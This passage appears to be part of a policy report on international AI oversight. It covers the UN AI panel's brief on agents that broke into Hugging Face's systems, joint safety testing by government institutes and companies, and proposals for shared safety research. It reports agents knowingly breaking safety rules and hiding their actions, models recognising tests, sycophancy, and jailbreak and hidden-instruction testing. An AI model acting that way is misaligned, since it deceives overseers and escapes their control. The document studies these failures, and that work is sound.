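They also criticised the panel's evidence. They thought its claims about AI's capabilities relied heavily on research by developers and people close to them, even though the panel warns against relying on companies' assessments of their own models. Such research is hard to avoid while companies control access, but the panel could mark these sources, as the *International AI Safety Report* does with an asterisk.

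Other critics wanted the panel to pay more attention to who builds AI. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* objects that the panel's definition of AI mentions systems that learn from "experience" but omits the people and companies that make them. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* accepts the panel's account of concentrated power but doubts that a UN-backed fund for AI would fix it. A country can build its own data centres and still depend on American chips, cloud services and models. The panel itself had warned about this kind of dependence and said only that such a fund "may help".

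### A brief on a current incident

The panel had planned briefs on subjects such as child safety and the environment, but it first published one on the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The break-in took place between May and July 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The panel published the brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York.

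About two months is quick for a committee of 40. The brief needed no approval from governments or the UN, and the panel released it as an "advance unedited version". Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The panel has no power to investigate, so it had to rely on what others had disclosed, including METR's August report on the incident.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew two lessons. The immediate one was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The more serious one was that current training can produce agents with aims of their own, which they may pursue by knowingly breaking safety rules and hiding what they do. A company can fix the first problem by securing its test systems, but the second could recur even in a well-secured system if the agent is capable enough. The panel also warned against being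 reassured by uncertainty about whether a severe loss of control will happen.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel chose the wrong case and misread it. In their view, the agents behaved as expected of a system with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules. They attributed the failure to the company and considered legal liability the established remedy. They also objected to language that gives software human motives, such as a passage in which agents "willingly" risked their reward to benefit the group.

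The complaint about language is fair. The brief explains that words like "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but "willingly" is hard to read that way. The argument about responsibility seems less damaging. A court could hold a company liable for an agent's actions without knowing why the agent took them, though an engineer would need to know why to prevent a repetition. The brief also discusses liability, along with the difficulty of proving what caused a loss and of covering losses too large for one firm.

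The brief succeeded on speed, giving governments an assessment while the incident was still in the news. Its quality is harder to judge because the panel has not explained who checked the draft or whether any members disagreed.

### Employees, donors and disclosure

Four members work mainly for large American technology companies. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. The Oxford design would have excluded all four from its main committee, but the ozone technology panel would have admitted them if they publicly declared their interests.

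Company staff are usually included for their inside knowledge, but that reason is only moderately strong here. OpenAI and Anthropic have no employees on the panel, and a Microsoft scientist who works on development projects in Africa may know little about how the company tests its most capable models. Members also serve in a personal capacity, so they have no authority to share their employers' confidential data. The panel may therefore be accepting conflicts of interest without getting much evidence in return.

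On 25 September, four days after the brief appeared, the British newspaper *Byline Times* made a broader accusation. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. It also said that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the investigation.

The panel lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which comes from the fortune of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. The list gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate money from help in kind. The panel acknowledges that without these donors it "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities".

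Some members have clearer ties to AI developers through their affiliations. Three work for companies with a financial stake in OpenAI or Anthropic. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Google and Salesforce have invested in Anthropic. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. Its backers at its 2025 launch included Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round, and Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

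None of this shows that a donor or an employer influenced the text. The two kinds of tie would also tend to influence it differently, since an employee of an investor has a reason to go easy on the companies, while LawZero's donors support it because they take the dangers of AI seriously. The Umeå researchers similarly wrote that the July report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrored the research of some prominent members. They did not doubt those members' integrity, but they wanted the panel to explain how it ranked its subjects.

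The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but does not prohibit such conflicts, so the UN's acknowledgement is not an admission that anyone broke the rules. When the panel explains its independence in general terms, it cites this duty to disclose and the fact that members serve in a personal capacity. As UN "experts on mission", members also promise not to accept instructions from governments or anyone else. But an employee can have an interest in a company's success without receiving instructions.

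Outsiders cannot check the disclosures. The panel's biographies give members' jobs but no shareholdings, grants or consulting fees, and the July report contained no individual declarations. Tech Policy Press compares this with the European Medicines Agency, which has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, and with the climate panel, where a standing committee reviews declarations in confidence. Either system would be an improvement. The Umeå researchers also wanted rules on when members must step aside, and they wanted donations to be pooled so that no donor's money could be linked to a particular report.

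The critics disclosed their own ties. Dignum sat on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press has received grants from the Omidyar Network.

### One judgement or two?

The UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* agree on much about frontier AI. Both warn that capabilities are advancing faster than safeguards, that models can recognise when they are being tested, and that governments face an evidence dilemma. The two groups overlap considerably, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

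Besides Bengio, at least four of the UN panel's members contributed to the first full safety report. Hoda Heidari was one of its writers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers, and Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee on the report's advisory panel. Amandeep Singh Gill, who now coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee on that advisory panel.

The evidence overlaps too. The UN panel partly repeats the 2026 safety report, citing it directly for several main points, including the evidence dilemma and the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Both also draw on the same clinical study of doctors who became worse at spotting tumours after using AI.

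The formula for correlated experts shows roughly how much this matters. If each report is treated as one expert, with equal accuracy and a correlation of r between their errors, the two together are worth 2/(1 + r) independent reports. That is about 1.7 if r is 0.2 and about 1.1 if r is 0.8. Nobody has measured r, but 0.8 seems closer on loss of control, where the reports share a leader and much of the literature.

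Bengio has more influence over the safety report than over the UN panel. As chair of the report, he has the final say on its text, while as co-chair of the panel he has to persuade 39 colleagues, including specialists in children's rights, linguistics and public health. The panel judges questions about languages, education and the needs of poorer countries largely independently of the report. However, few of its members study how AI agents evade oversight, so on that subject the others probably defer to those who do.

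At the New Delhi summit in February, Bengio identified the rapid rise of autonomous agents as a key emerging risk, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Seven months later, the UN panel devoted its first brief to agents. This choice may reflect Bengio's priorities as co-chair, but a break-in by AI agents would have been an obvious subject under almost any leadership.

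The panel could make its judgement more independent by asking members who had no part in the safety report to lead its work on frontier risks, and by recording where the two reports differ. It could also elect a different co-chair, but it would then lose the leadership of one of the world's best-known AI researchers, and governments would probably give it less attention.

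## Government testing institutes and company forums

The UN panel cannot test AI systems itself, so it had to judge the break-in at Hugging Face from what others disclosed. Governments' AI institutes and the companies can test them. The institutes have formed an international network and the companies an industry forum, and members of both have tried testing the same models. These trials show whether testers who work separately reach the same answer about the same system. If they don't, a panel that cites a single test may be reporting a result peculiar to one tester's methods.

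### The network of institutes

AI institutes and similar government offices launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) names ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The members are technical bodies, and the network has no power over companies. Staff meet alongside AI conferences and summits, and one member coordinates the work. The US institute was the first chair, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is coordinating in 2026, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

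In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the new focus reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade publication MLex headlined its report *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes that year, so politics probably played a part. The new name also fits the network's work, which has focused more on how to test models than on which ones are safe.

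The network has published three joint testing exercises. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, went through the published records to establish what each member did:

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Second, February 2025 | Third, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Maths, reading and general knowledge | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking | AI agents: fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking |
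| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Members recorded as running models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK, Australia | Singapore, UK, France, South Korea, Australia, EU |

### Three institutes, one model

The pilot is the most informative of the three about agreement, because the institutes published their scores side by side. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these results, in per cent:

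| Institute | Maths problems (GSM8K) | Reading test (SQuAD2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The maths problems were at primary school level. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one. The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and found that the gap arose because they had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and their programs extracted the final answer in different ways. After the correction, Singapore's error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so the test had caused more than 60% of the mistakes first attributed to the model. The UK and US scores still differed by 1.6 points, more than the sum of their margins of error.

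The reading test included questions that the passage could not answer, to see whether the model would make something up. The institutes deliberately used different instructions. The Americans asked the model to reason step by step and spent time refining their instructions, while the British and Singaporeans gave it basic ones. The American score was 9.4 points higher than the British score. I don't think either team was wrong. The American figure is closer to what the model can do with careful instructions, and the British figure to what a casual user would get. The difference could be serious for a dangerous capability, since an attacker will take the trouble to write good instructions and a tester in a hurry may not.

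Three competent teams testing a public model on school maths disagreed at first and agreed fairly well after they conferred, but by then they were no longer independent. If every institute ran the same code, their scores would match even when the code was wrong, which is the problem of correlated errors again. First scores from separate set-ups are therefore worth publishing along with the corrected ones, as the institutes did here.

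### Ten languages and an unreliable judge

The institutes' second exercise tested whether safeguards work in languages other than English. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe translating more than 6,000 prompts into languages including French, Kiswahili and Telugu and giving them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. Human annotators found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Results were slightly worse in most languages than in English, and safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks.

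Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin on slightly different computing set-ups. The Japanese team found that attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. In Singapore's run, jailbreaks also worked unusually well in Japanese, but the two runs' figures can't be compared closely because an AI judge scored the Japanese team's run and people scored Singapore's.

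An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's answers. Institutes want to use AI judges because people are slow and expensive. In this exercise, the judge disagreed with human annotators on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. In one set of 800 Japanese answers, the judge passed 59 of the 111 that people judged unacceptable and rejected none that people had accepted. Across the languages, the most common reason for disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then supplied the harmful material anyway.

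Human annotators also disagreed with one another, sometimes for good reasons. Canada's annotators noted that a prompt meant to test copyright violation asked about T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. An answer that helps someone break the law in one country may be harmless in another, and better measurement would not make annotators in the two countries agree.

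### Agents

The third exercise covered AI agents. Nine members took part, but the United States did not. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on its two strands. In the strand led by Singapore, two agents received 156 tasks per language and a set of simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent but either had a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page the agent would read, or left out details a careful assistant would ask about.

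One agent passed about 46% of its tasks on average and the other about 23%. These figures don't measure safety alone, because an agent could fail by behaving dangerously, refusing a harmless task or being unable to use its tools. Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. The Canadian team found that both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were less able to carry out the instructions in Farsi. The team expected the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

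Two AI judges did worse at grading agents than a single judge had done at grading conversations in the earlier exercise. They disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were generally least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An agent's long record of actions is plausibly harder to grade than a single answer, but the comparison is loose because the models and tasks had changed between the exercises.

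In the hacking strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models. They ran a common baseline to make sure their set-ups were consistent, and then each varied different settings, such as the limit on how much text a model could produce. Most of the settings made little difference, but the choice of test made a large one. The better model solved 67.5% of the problems in one collection and 10.5% in the other.

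The teams also found flaws in the tests. A keyword search found signs of technical faults, such as missing files, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One problem gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In the write-up, the detailed results show that randomness in a model's answers hurt Model E and barely affected Model F, but the summary of key findings reverses the two. Anyone comparing testers' conclusions therefore needs to see the data as well as the summary.

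Adan and colleagues found no further joint exercise by the network up to October 2026, but two members have continued on their own. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a test with South Korea, completed in January, that checked whether agents can do everyday jobs without leaking sensitive data.

### What the institutes agree on

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement about testing. They said testers should decide a test's purpose before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, read transcripts to catch mistakes, and state how uncertain the results are. Most of this is ordinary scientific practice, but the exercises show why the members needed to write it down. The members left five questions open, including how much to publish about methods that could help an attacker.

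Their first full guidance followed in July, at a meeting in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published under the network's new initials, NAAIMES, settles the issue raised by the pilot's reading test. Testers should always score answers the same way but may prompt models differently, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. They should also check a sample of the automated scores against human judgement.

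The guidance covers only automated tests that already exist. It leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards, how models tend to behave, trials of how much AI helps people with a task, and the interpretation of results. These areas include most of what experts dispute about frontier AI. Governments now agree on how to measure how well a model answers exam questions, but not yet on how to decide whether it would sabotage its overseers. The members sensibly chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably start with them. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) promises further work on agents.

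### Who does the testing

Adan and colleagues' main criticism is that a country can take part in a joint test without being able to run one. In every exercise, the leading institutes also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya annotated and analysed the Kiswahili answers in the second exercise and wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation in the third, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them within its own framework. The records show no model runs by Kenya in any exercise, so they provide no evidence that it could repeat the evaluation without help.

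Poverty does not fully explain this, because the records show none by Canada either. The reports may also omit work that members did, and some members may have preferred a smaller role. Dividing the work saves money, and the number of members recorded as running models rose from three to four to six. Still, the criticism affects whether the tests are independent. If Singapore runs the model and eight partners annotate the output, the partners can catch a bad translation or a lenient judge, but any fault in Singapore's set-up will affect all their results. Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work.

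*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) takes a harsher view, holding that the United States withdrew from joint testing and that the network's coordinating role is "increasingly nominal". The United States did not take part in the third exercise, which fits that description. But the UK institute still listed it as a member in July 2026, and the US standards agency publicised the network's points of agreement in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. This looks more like a partial retreat, in which the United States has stopped testing with the other members but still works with them to agree on how to test. Such a retreat would be a serious loss for the network, which was once considered as a possible host for a global report, because the American institute works with most of the leading companies.

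### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum is a non-profit funded by its member companies. The companies and other donors also created a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research, which is small compared with what any of the companies spends on training models.

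In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information. It covers weaknesses in models and safeguards, such as a new jailbreak; threats, such as attempts to break in or misuse a model; and worrying capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The agreement is useful because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's, and the company that discovers it has little commercial reason to warn a rival. Cybersecurity firms and banks have had similar arrangements for decades.

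The companies do not publish what they tell one another. Outsiders know the categories of information shared, but not how many warnings members have sent, how serious they were or whether anyone acted on them. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing a working jailbreak before companies have fixed it would help attackers. Competition law also makes rivals careful about what they exchange. The Forum could still publish a yearly count of warnings and the typical response time, which would let outsiders judge whether the agreement has any effect.

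Since 2024 the Forum has published technical reports on how its members assess dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they apply, how they set the thresholds that trigger extra precautions, and what outside assessors can contribute. The reports provide a useful common vocabulary, but they describe practices in general terms and do not compare one member's model or safeguards with another's. The Forum has therefore produced no evidence on whether two companies would reach the same verdict about the same system, and two of its members had to make their own arrangement to get it.

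### When OpenAI and Anthropic swapped models

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company switched off some of the outer safeguards that would have interfered with the other's tests, which an ordinary customer could not have arranged.

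Anthropic's researchers found no model from either company severely misaligned, but all of them behaved worryingly in some artificial situations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude or o3 to help simulated users with plainly harmful projects. Most of the models, though not o3, flattered users or went along with their delusions to some degree. OpenAI's researchers found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, but weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting some jailbreaks. Claude often declined to answer factual questions, so it answered fewer than OpenAI's models but also made fewer errors.

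The companies used different tests, so the exercise shows only roughly whether their findings agree. They broadly agreed on o3. Anthropic judged it at least as well aligned as its own models overall, and OpenAI found that o3 and Sonnet 4 were among the least likely to deceive in its scenarios. On misuse, Claude looked stronger in Anthropic's tests and weaker in OpenAI's. These results are compatible because Anthropic's criticism fell mainly on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while OpenAI compared Claude with o3 and o4-mini, and because refusing an open request for help is a different skill from resisting a disguised one. But a reader who saw only one company's findings could misjudge which developer's safeguards were better.

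Both companies published results that favoured the competitor, which is evidence that they did not simply mark each other down. But they chose the tests themselves, and each knew its own models far better than the other's. Researchers who develop a test while studying Claude will tend to look for faults that Claude has had. Anthropic acknowledged that the comparisons were not exact.

The arrangement also depended on goodwill. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking the terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing, and OpenAI's side described the dispute as unrelated to the joint tests. A company can also withdraw access because a test result embarrassed it.

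That October Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that automates tests of this kind, and tried it on 14 models from several developers. Anyone with ordinary access to a model can now repeat such tests, so companies need less negotiation to check a rival's model. But as more testers use Petri, more of them will miss the same problems.

### Access by permission

Government institutes can test a released model whenever they like, and the network's joint exercises relied mostly on models that anyone could download. But like rival companies, the institutes generally need the developer's consent to test a frontier model before release or with its safeguards removed. The developer can offer a few days of testing instead of a few weeks, or an earlier version of the model. The EU is a partial exception, since its AI Act lets the Commission demand access to evaluate general-purpose models.

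After AI agents broke into companies' systems in the summer of 2026, the White House completed a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, but kept it voluntary, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

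Defenders of voluntary access can point to results. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Each tried publicly known jailbreaks and found that they usually worked, so two testers agreed about the same unreleased system, though on a fairly easy question. In 2025 the American institute found a way for an attacker to take over sessions of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. Companies may also be franker with testers who cannot fine them, and a legal right to test a model is of little use to an institute without the staff to run the tests.

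These are good reasons to keep the cooperation, but they don't show that it would continue if a finding threatened a major release. The companies that have cooperated most also most want a reputation for safety. A legal minimum, such as a fixed period of access before release, would matter mainly for the others.

Critics of the Forum complain that its members fund it, choose its subjects and decide what to publish. A company forum is unlikely to study whether its members should build their next models more slowly. The Forum's defenders would reply that it never offered to study this, and that engineers who run frontier models know about failures that nobody else has seen. The ozone technology panel used such knowledge well, but it had to report minority views and it answered questions set by governments, whereas no outside body sets the Forum's questions.

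Government institutes and companies could make up for some of each other's weaknesses by testing the same model together, since the developer knows the model and the institutes have no stake in its sales. A developer and two institutes could each test it before release, write down their methods in advance as the pilot's participants suggested, and publish their first scores as well as any corrected ones. If the first scores differed, a scientific panel would learn how far to trust any single score.

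## A joint research project for AI safety

Some disputes about frontier AI need experiments that nobody has run, so a review of published papers can't settle them. For example, to find out whether models behave well only because they recognise tests, researchers could train two large models in the same way, except that the second model's training data would contain no text about AI testing, and then give both a chance to break a rule. Few universities could pay for this experiment at frontier scale, and a company would have to divert computing power from its next product.

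### The AI Safety Project

Ho and colleagues proposed the AI Safety Project in 2023 for research too large or too unprofitable for anyone to do alone. It would have its own engineers, a great deal of computing power, and access to advanced models under agreements with the companies that make them. Leading researchers from many institutions would work there on making AI more reliable and harder to misuse. The project was modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and ITER, an international fusion project. Governments run both, but Ho and colleagues thought companies and civil society had too much of the relevant expertise for governments to run the AI project alone.

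Ho and colleagues argue that safety research is a public good. A company that discovers a better safeguard pays for the work, while everyone benefits, so companies will probably do too little of it. They expected the American and British governments, AI companies and campaign groups to start the project, because other countries were less worried about the risks. Membership would widen later, so that developers elsewhere would trust the results and use them. The project would publish its safety findings, but members could jointly own any commercially valuable inventions, which would give them a reason to join.

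One of the two main doubts Ho and colleagues had was whether companies would allow enough access to their models. A visiting researcher might copy a model's parameters, train an imitation on its answers, or learn enough about its design to rebuild it. The company would lose its most valuable asset, and dangerous capabilities might spread. Ho and colleagues suggested restricting membership, dividing information so that few people see everything, and reviewing results internally before publication. They also pointed out that much research needs only limited access. Researchers can design tests and attack safeguards by sending queries to a model. Studying how a model works inside requires its parameters, but an older and less sensitive model may be good enough.

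The suggestion about older models looks better now than in 2023. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) puts the best open-weight models, which anyone can study without permission, 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. But these models don't help with behaviour that appears only in the newest systems, which is what people arguing over loss of control most want to know about. Restricting membership is also hard to reconcile with the plan to widen it.

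The other doubt was that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies. People who work alongside a model's developers learn things about it that outsiders miss, and a company that lost its safety staff might build its next model less carefully. Ho and colleagues suggested joint appointments or advisory roles for company researchers. This would probably let both the project and the companies use their expertise, but someone with two employers may hesitate to publish a finding that embarrasses one of them.

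The shortage of researchers may also ease if AI agents can do some of their work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents tried to correct ten faults in a model, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip, and repeated the process to improve the model's scores on public safety tests. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same tests. The agents' best methods beat the researchers', and starting the agents with human ideas did not help.

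Eight hours is a short time for research, and the experiment covered only faults that existing tests can measure. It provides little evidence about harder problems, such as supervising a system that knows more than its supervisors. But if the result holds even partly for those problems, a joint project would need fewer star researchers, and more computing power and model access, than Ho and colleagues imagined.

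### What CERN and ITER delivered

CERN runs particle accelerators on the French-Swiss border, and its convention dates from 1 July 1953, according to *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025). ITER is building an experimental reactor in southern France to test whether fusion, the process that powers the sun, could generate electricity.

| | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Founding agreement | Signed 1953, in force 1954 | Signed 2006, in force 2007 |
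| Members | 12 European states at first, 25 by 2025 | China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States |
| Cost | Roughly 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year from members | Over €20 billion to build, by most estimates |
| Who pays | Each state in proportion to national income, in cash | The EU about 45%, the others about 9% each, mostly in components |
| Who decides | One vote per state, with a simple majority for most decisions | Members seek consensus, and the most important decisions need unanimity |
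| First machine in use | 1957 | Planned for 2034 |

Within a year of starting CERN's first accelerator, physicists there had observed a rare kind of particle decay that theory predicted. The bigger discoveries took much longer, with the W and Z particles found in 1983 and the Higgs boson in 2012, nearly 18 years after governments approved the Large Hadron Collider. CERN also produced an unplanned invention, the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee proposed there in 1989 as a way for physicists to share information.

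ITER goes back to a 1985 meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, but governments took another 21 years to sign the agreement. They then expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the reactor to start in 2016. In 2024 the project's managers moved the start of research to 2034 and full fusion operation to 2039.

Part of the trouble comes from how the members share the work. Each wants its own industry to learn how to build a reactor, so most contributions arrive as components. South Korea and Europe, for example, divided the nine sections of the reactor vessel between them. In 2022 the project disclosed that the edges of some sections didn't match the design closely enough to be welded together without repairs. CERN mostly collects cash, so its managers can choose suppliers and change plans more easily.

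ITER has kept rivals together better than CERN has. American, Chinese and Russian engineers still work on the same reactor, while CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. A joint AI project meant to include both the United States and China would be politically more like ITER, but it would have to move faster than ITER has.

In 1958 CERN also set up a study group on fusion, which many people then expected to become a source of power. According to *Fusion divided* (2024), the group built an international network for exchanging reports and avoiding duplicate projects but failed to start joint research programmes. Sharing reports commits a government to very little, and most international work on AI safety has so far been of that kind.

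### Why an accelerator is easier to share

CERN's convention bars it from military work and requires it to make its results generally available. Governments could accept those terms because particle physics offered little immediate profit or military advantage. A frontier model, by contrast, is its developer's main product, and governments increasingly treat such models as strategic assets.

A model is also much easier to steal than a particle accelerator. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and would fit on a portable drive, while CERN's largest accelerator sits in a 27-kilometre tunnel. CERN can therefore share its machines with thousands of visitors and put experimental data online, as *The Link Between Large Scientific Collaboration and Productivity* (2024) describes, without losing what makes the laboratory valuable.

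CERN's members also had no better option than pooling their money. A small country could not build a large accelerator alone, and no company wanted to build one. With AI, companies already own the frontier models, so a joint laboratory would have to ask them for access or spend enormous sums building its own. Any model it built would soon be outdated, perhaps within a year, whereas CERN's Proton Synchrotron, which started in 1959, still supplies particles to the Large Hadron Collider.

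The analogy works better for computing power. A data centre is expensive and hard to move, and many teams can take turns using it. Governments could share one much as they share a particle accelerator. This would help with experiments on open models but would not settle the question of access to closed ones.

### A fund in place of a laboratory

The closest existing equivalent to the AI Safety Project is the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Alignment research is the study of how to build AI that follows human intentions and stays under human control. The fund began in July 2025 with over £15 million, and the UK government invited partners to contribute grants, cloud computing or venture funding for start-ups. The initial sum was large for the field. Open Philanthropy, the field's biggest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment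 and oversight projects the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

The partners now include the Canadian and Australian AI institutes, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and philanthropic bodies such as Schmidt Sciences. Total funding had reached £27 million by the time of the first awards, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in fourteen. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average roughly £450,000. At the launch, the fund also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the technology news site DIGIT. UK AISI researchers advise the projects.

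The programme funds several disciplines because UK AISI doubts that any single field will solve the problem. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Current optimisers produce capable models, but researchers cannot predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. The Stanford method should behave according to a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training away from bad outcomes. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives shape an AI system's behaviour, including what happens if its designers make it forget things.

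A third grant went to Bengio's LawZero for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, hoping to make it less likely to deceive anyone or pursue hidden aims.

The fund's announcements describe research plans but no findings yet, because the projects started only recently. Its future is uncertain despite the number of applicants. The institute initially said another round would open in the summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants.

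The fund also largely avoids the problem of model access. Grant holders can get computing time and credits for using models, but neither description of the programme offers them unreleased models or the parameters of closed ones, even though three leading developers are partners. A typical grant would not pay for the experiment with two large models either.

Companies also support outside researchers directly, on a smaller scale. In August 2026, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models. A broader European Union scheme, RAISE, launched that October. According to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026), its first contributors include Google DeepMind, Mistral and Nvidia, and contributions can include models and computing power for science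 in general.

### Agreement on what to study

Researchers have agreed on which experiments to run more easily than they have found the money to run them. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments met in Singapore to discuss priorities for technical safety research. They came from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. The meeting produced the Singapore Consensus, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls a "living document", open to further comment.

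The first edition divided the work into three areas. *Risk assessment* means estimating how likely and how severe a harm is. *Development* covers specifying what a system should do, building it and checking that it does so. *Control* means monitoring a system after release and intervening when it misbehaves. At a second meeting in May 2026, participants from 13 countries added *societal resilience*, which means preparing for the failures that prevention misses. Casper and Mindermann explain that growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

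The contributors included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. They took part as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything, but people from all these companies rarely put their names to the same document on frontier AI. The organisers based the draft on the *International AI Safety Report* and other reviews of research priorities, then revised it over several rounds of comments.

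Casper and Mindermann argue that rivals can share some safety research with little disadvantage to themselves, as Boeing and Airbus do with information about aviation safety. Their examples include methods for evaluating risks, standards for managing them, and ways to verify that a company is keeping its commitments. This seems right for much of the list, since no developer gains when another's model helps a terrorist. But it is hard to tell which research is safe to share. A difficult new test of hacking ability would help a company check whether its model is dangerous, but the company could also use the test to train a model to hack better.

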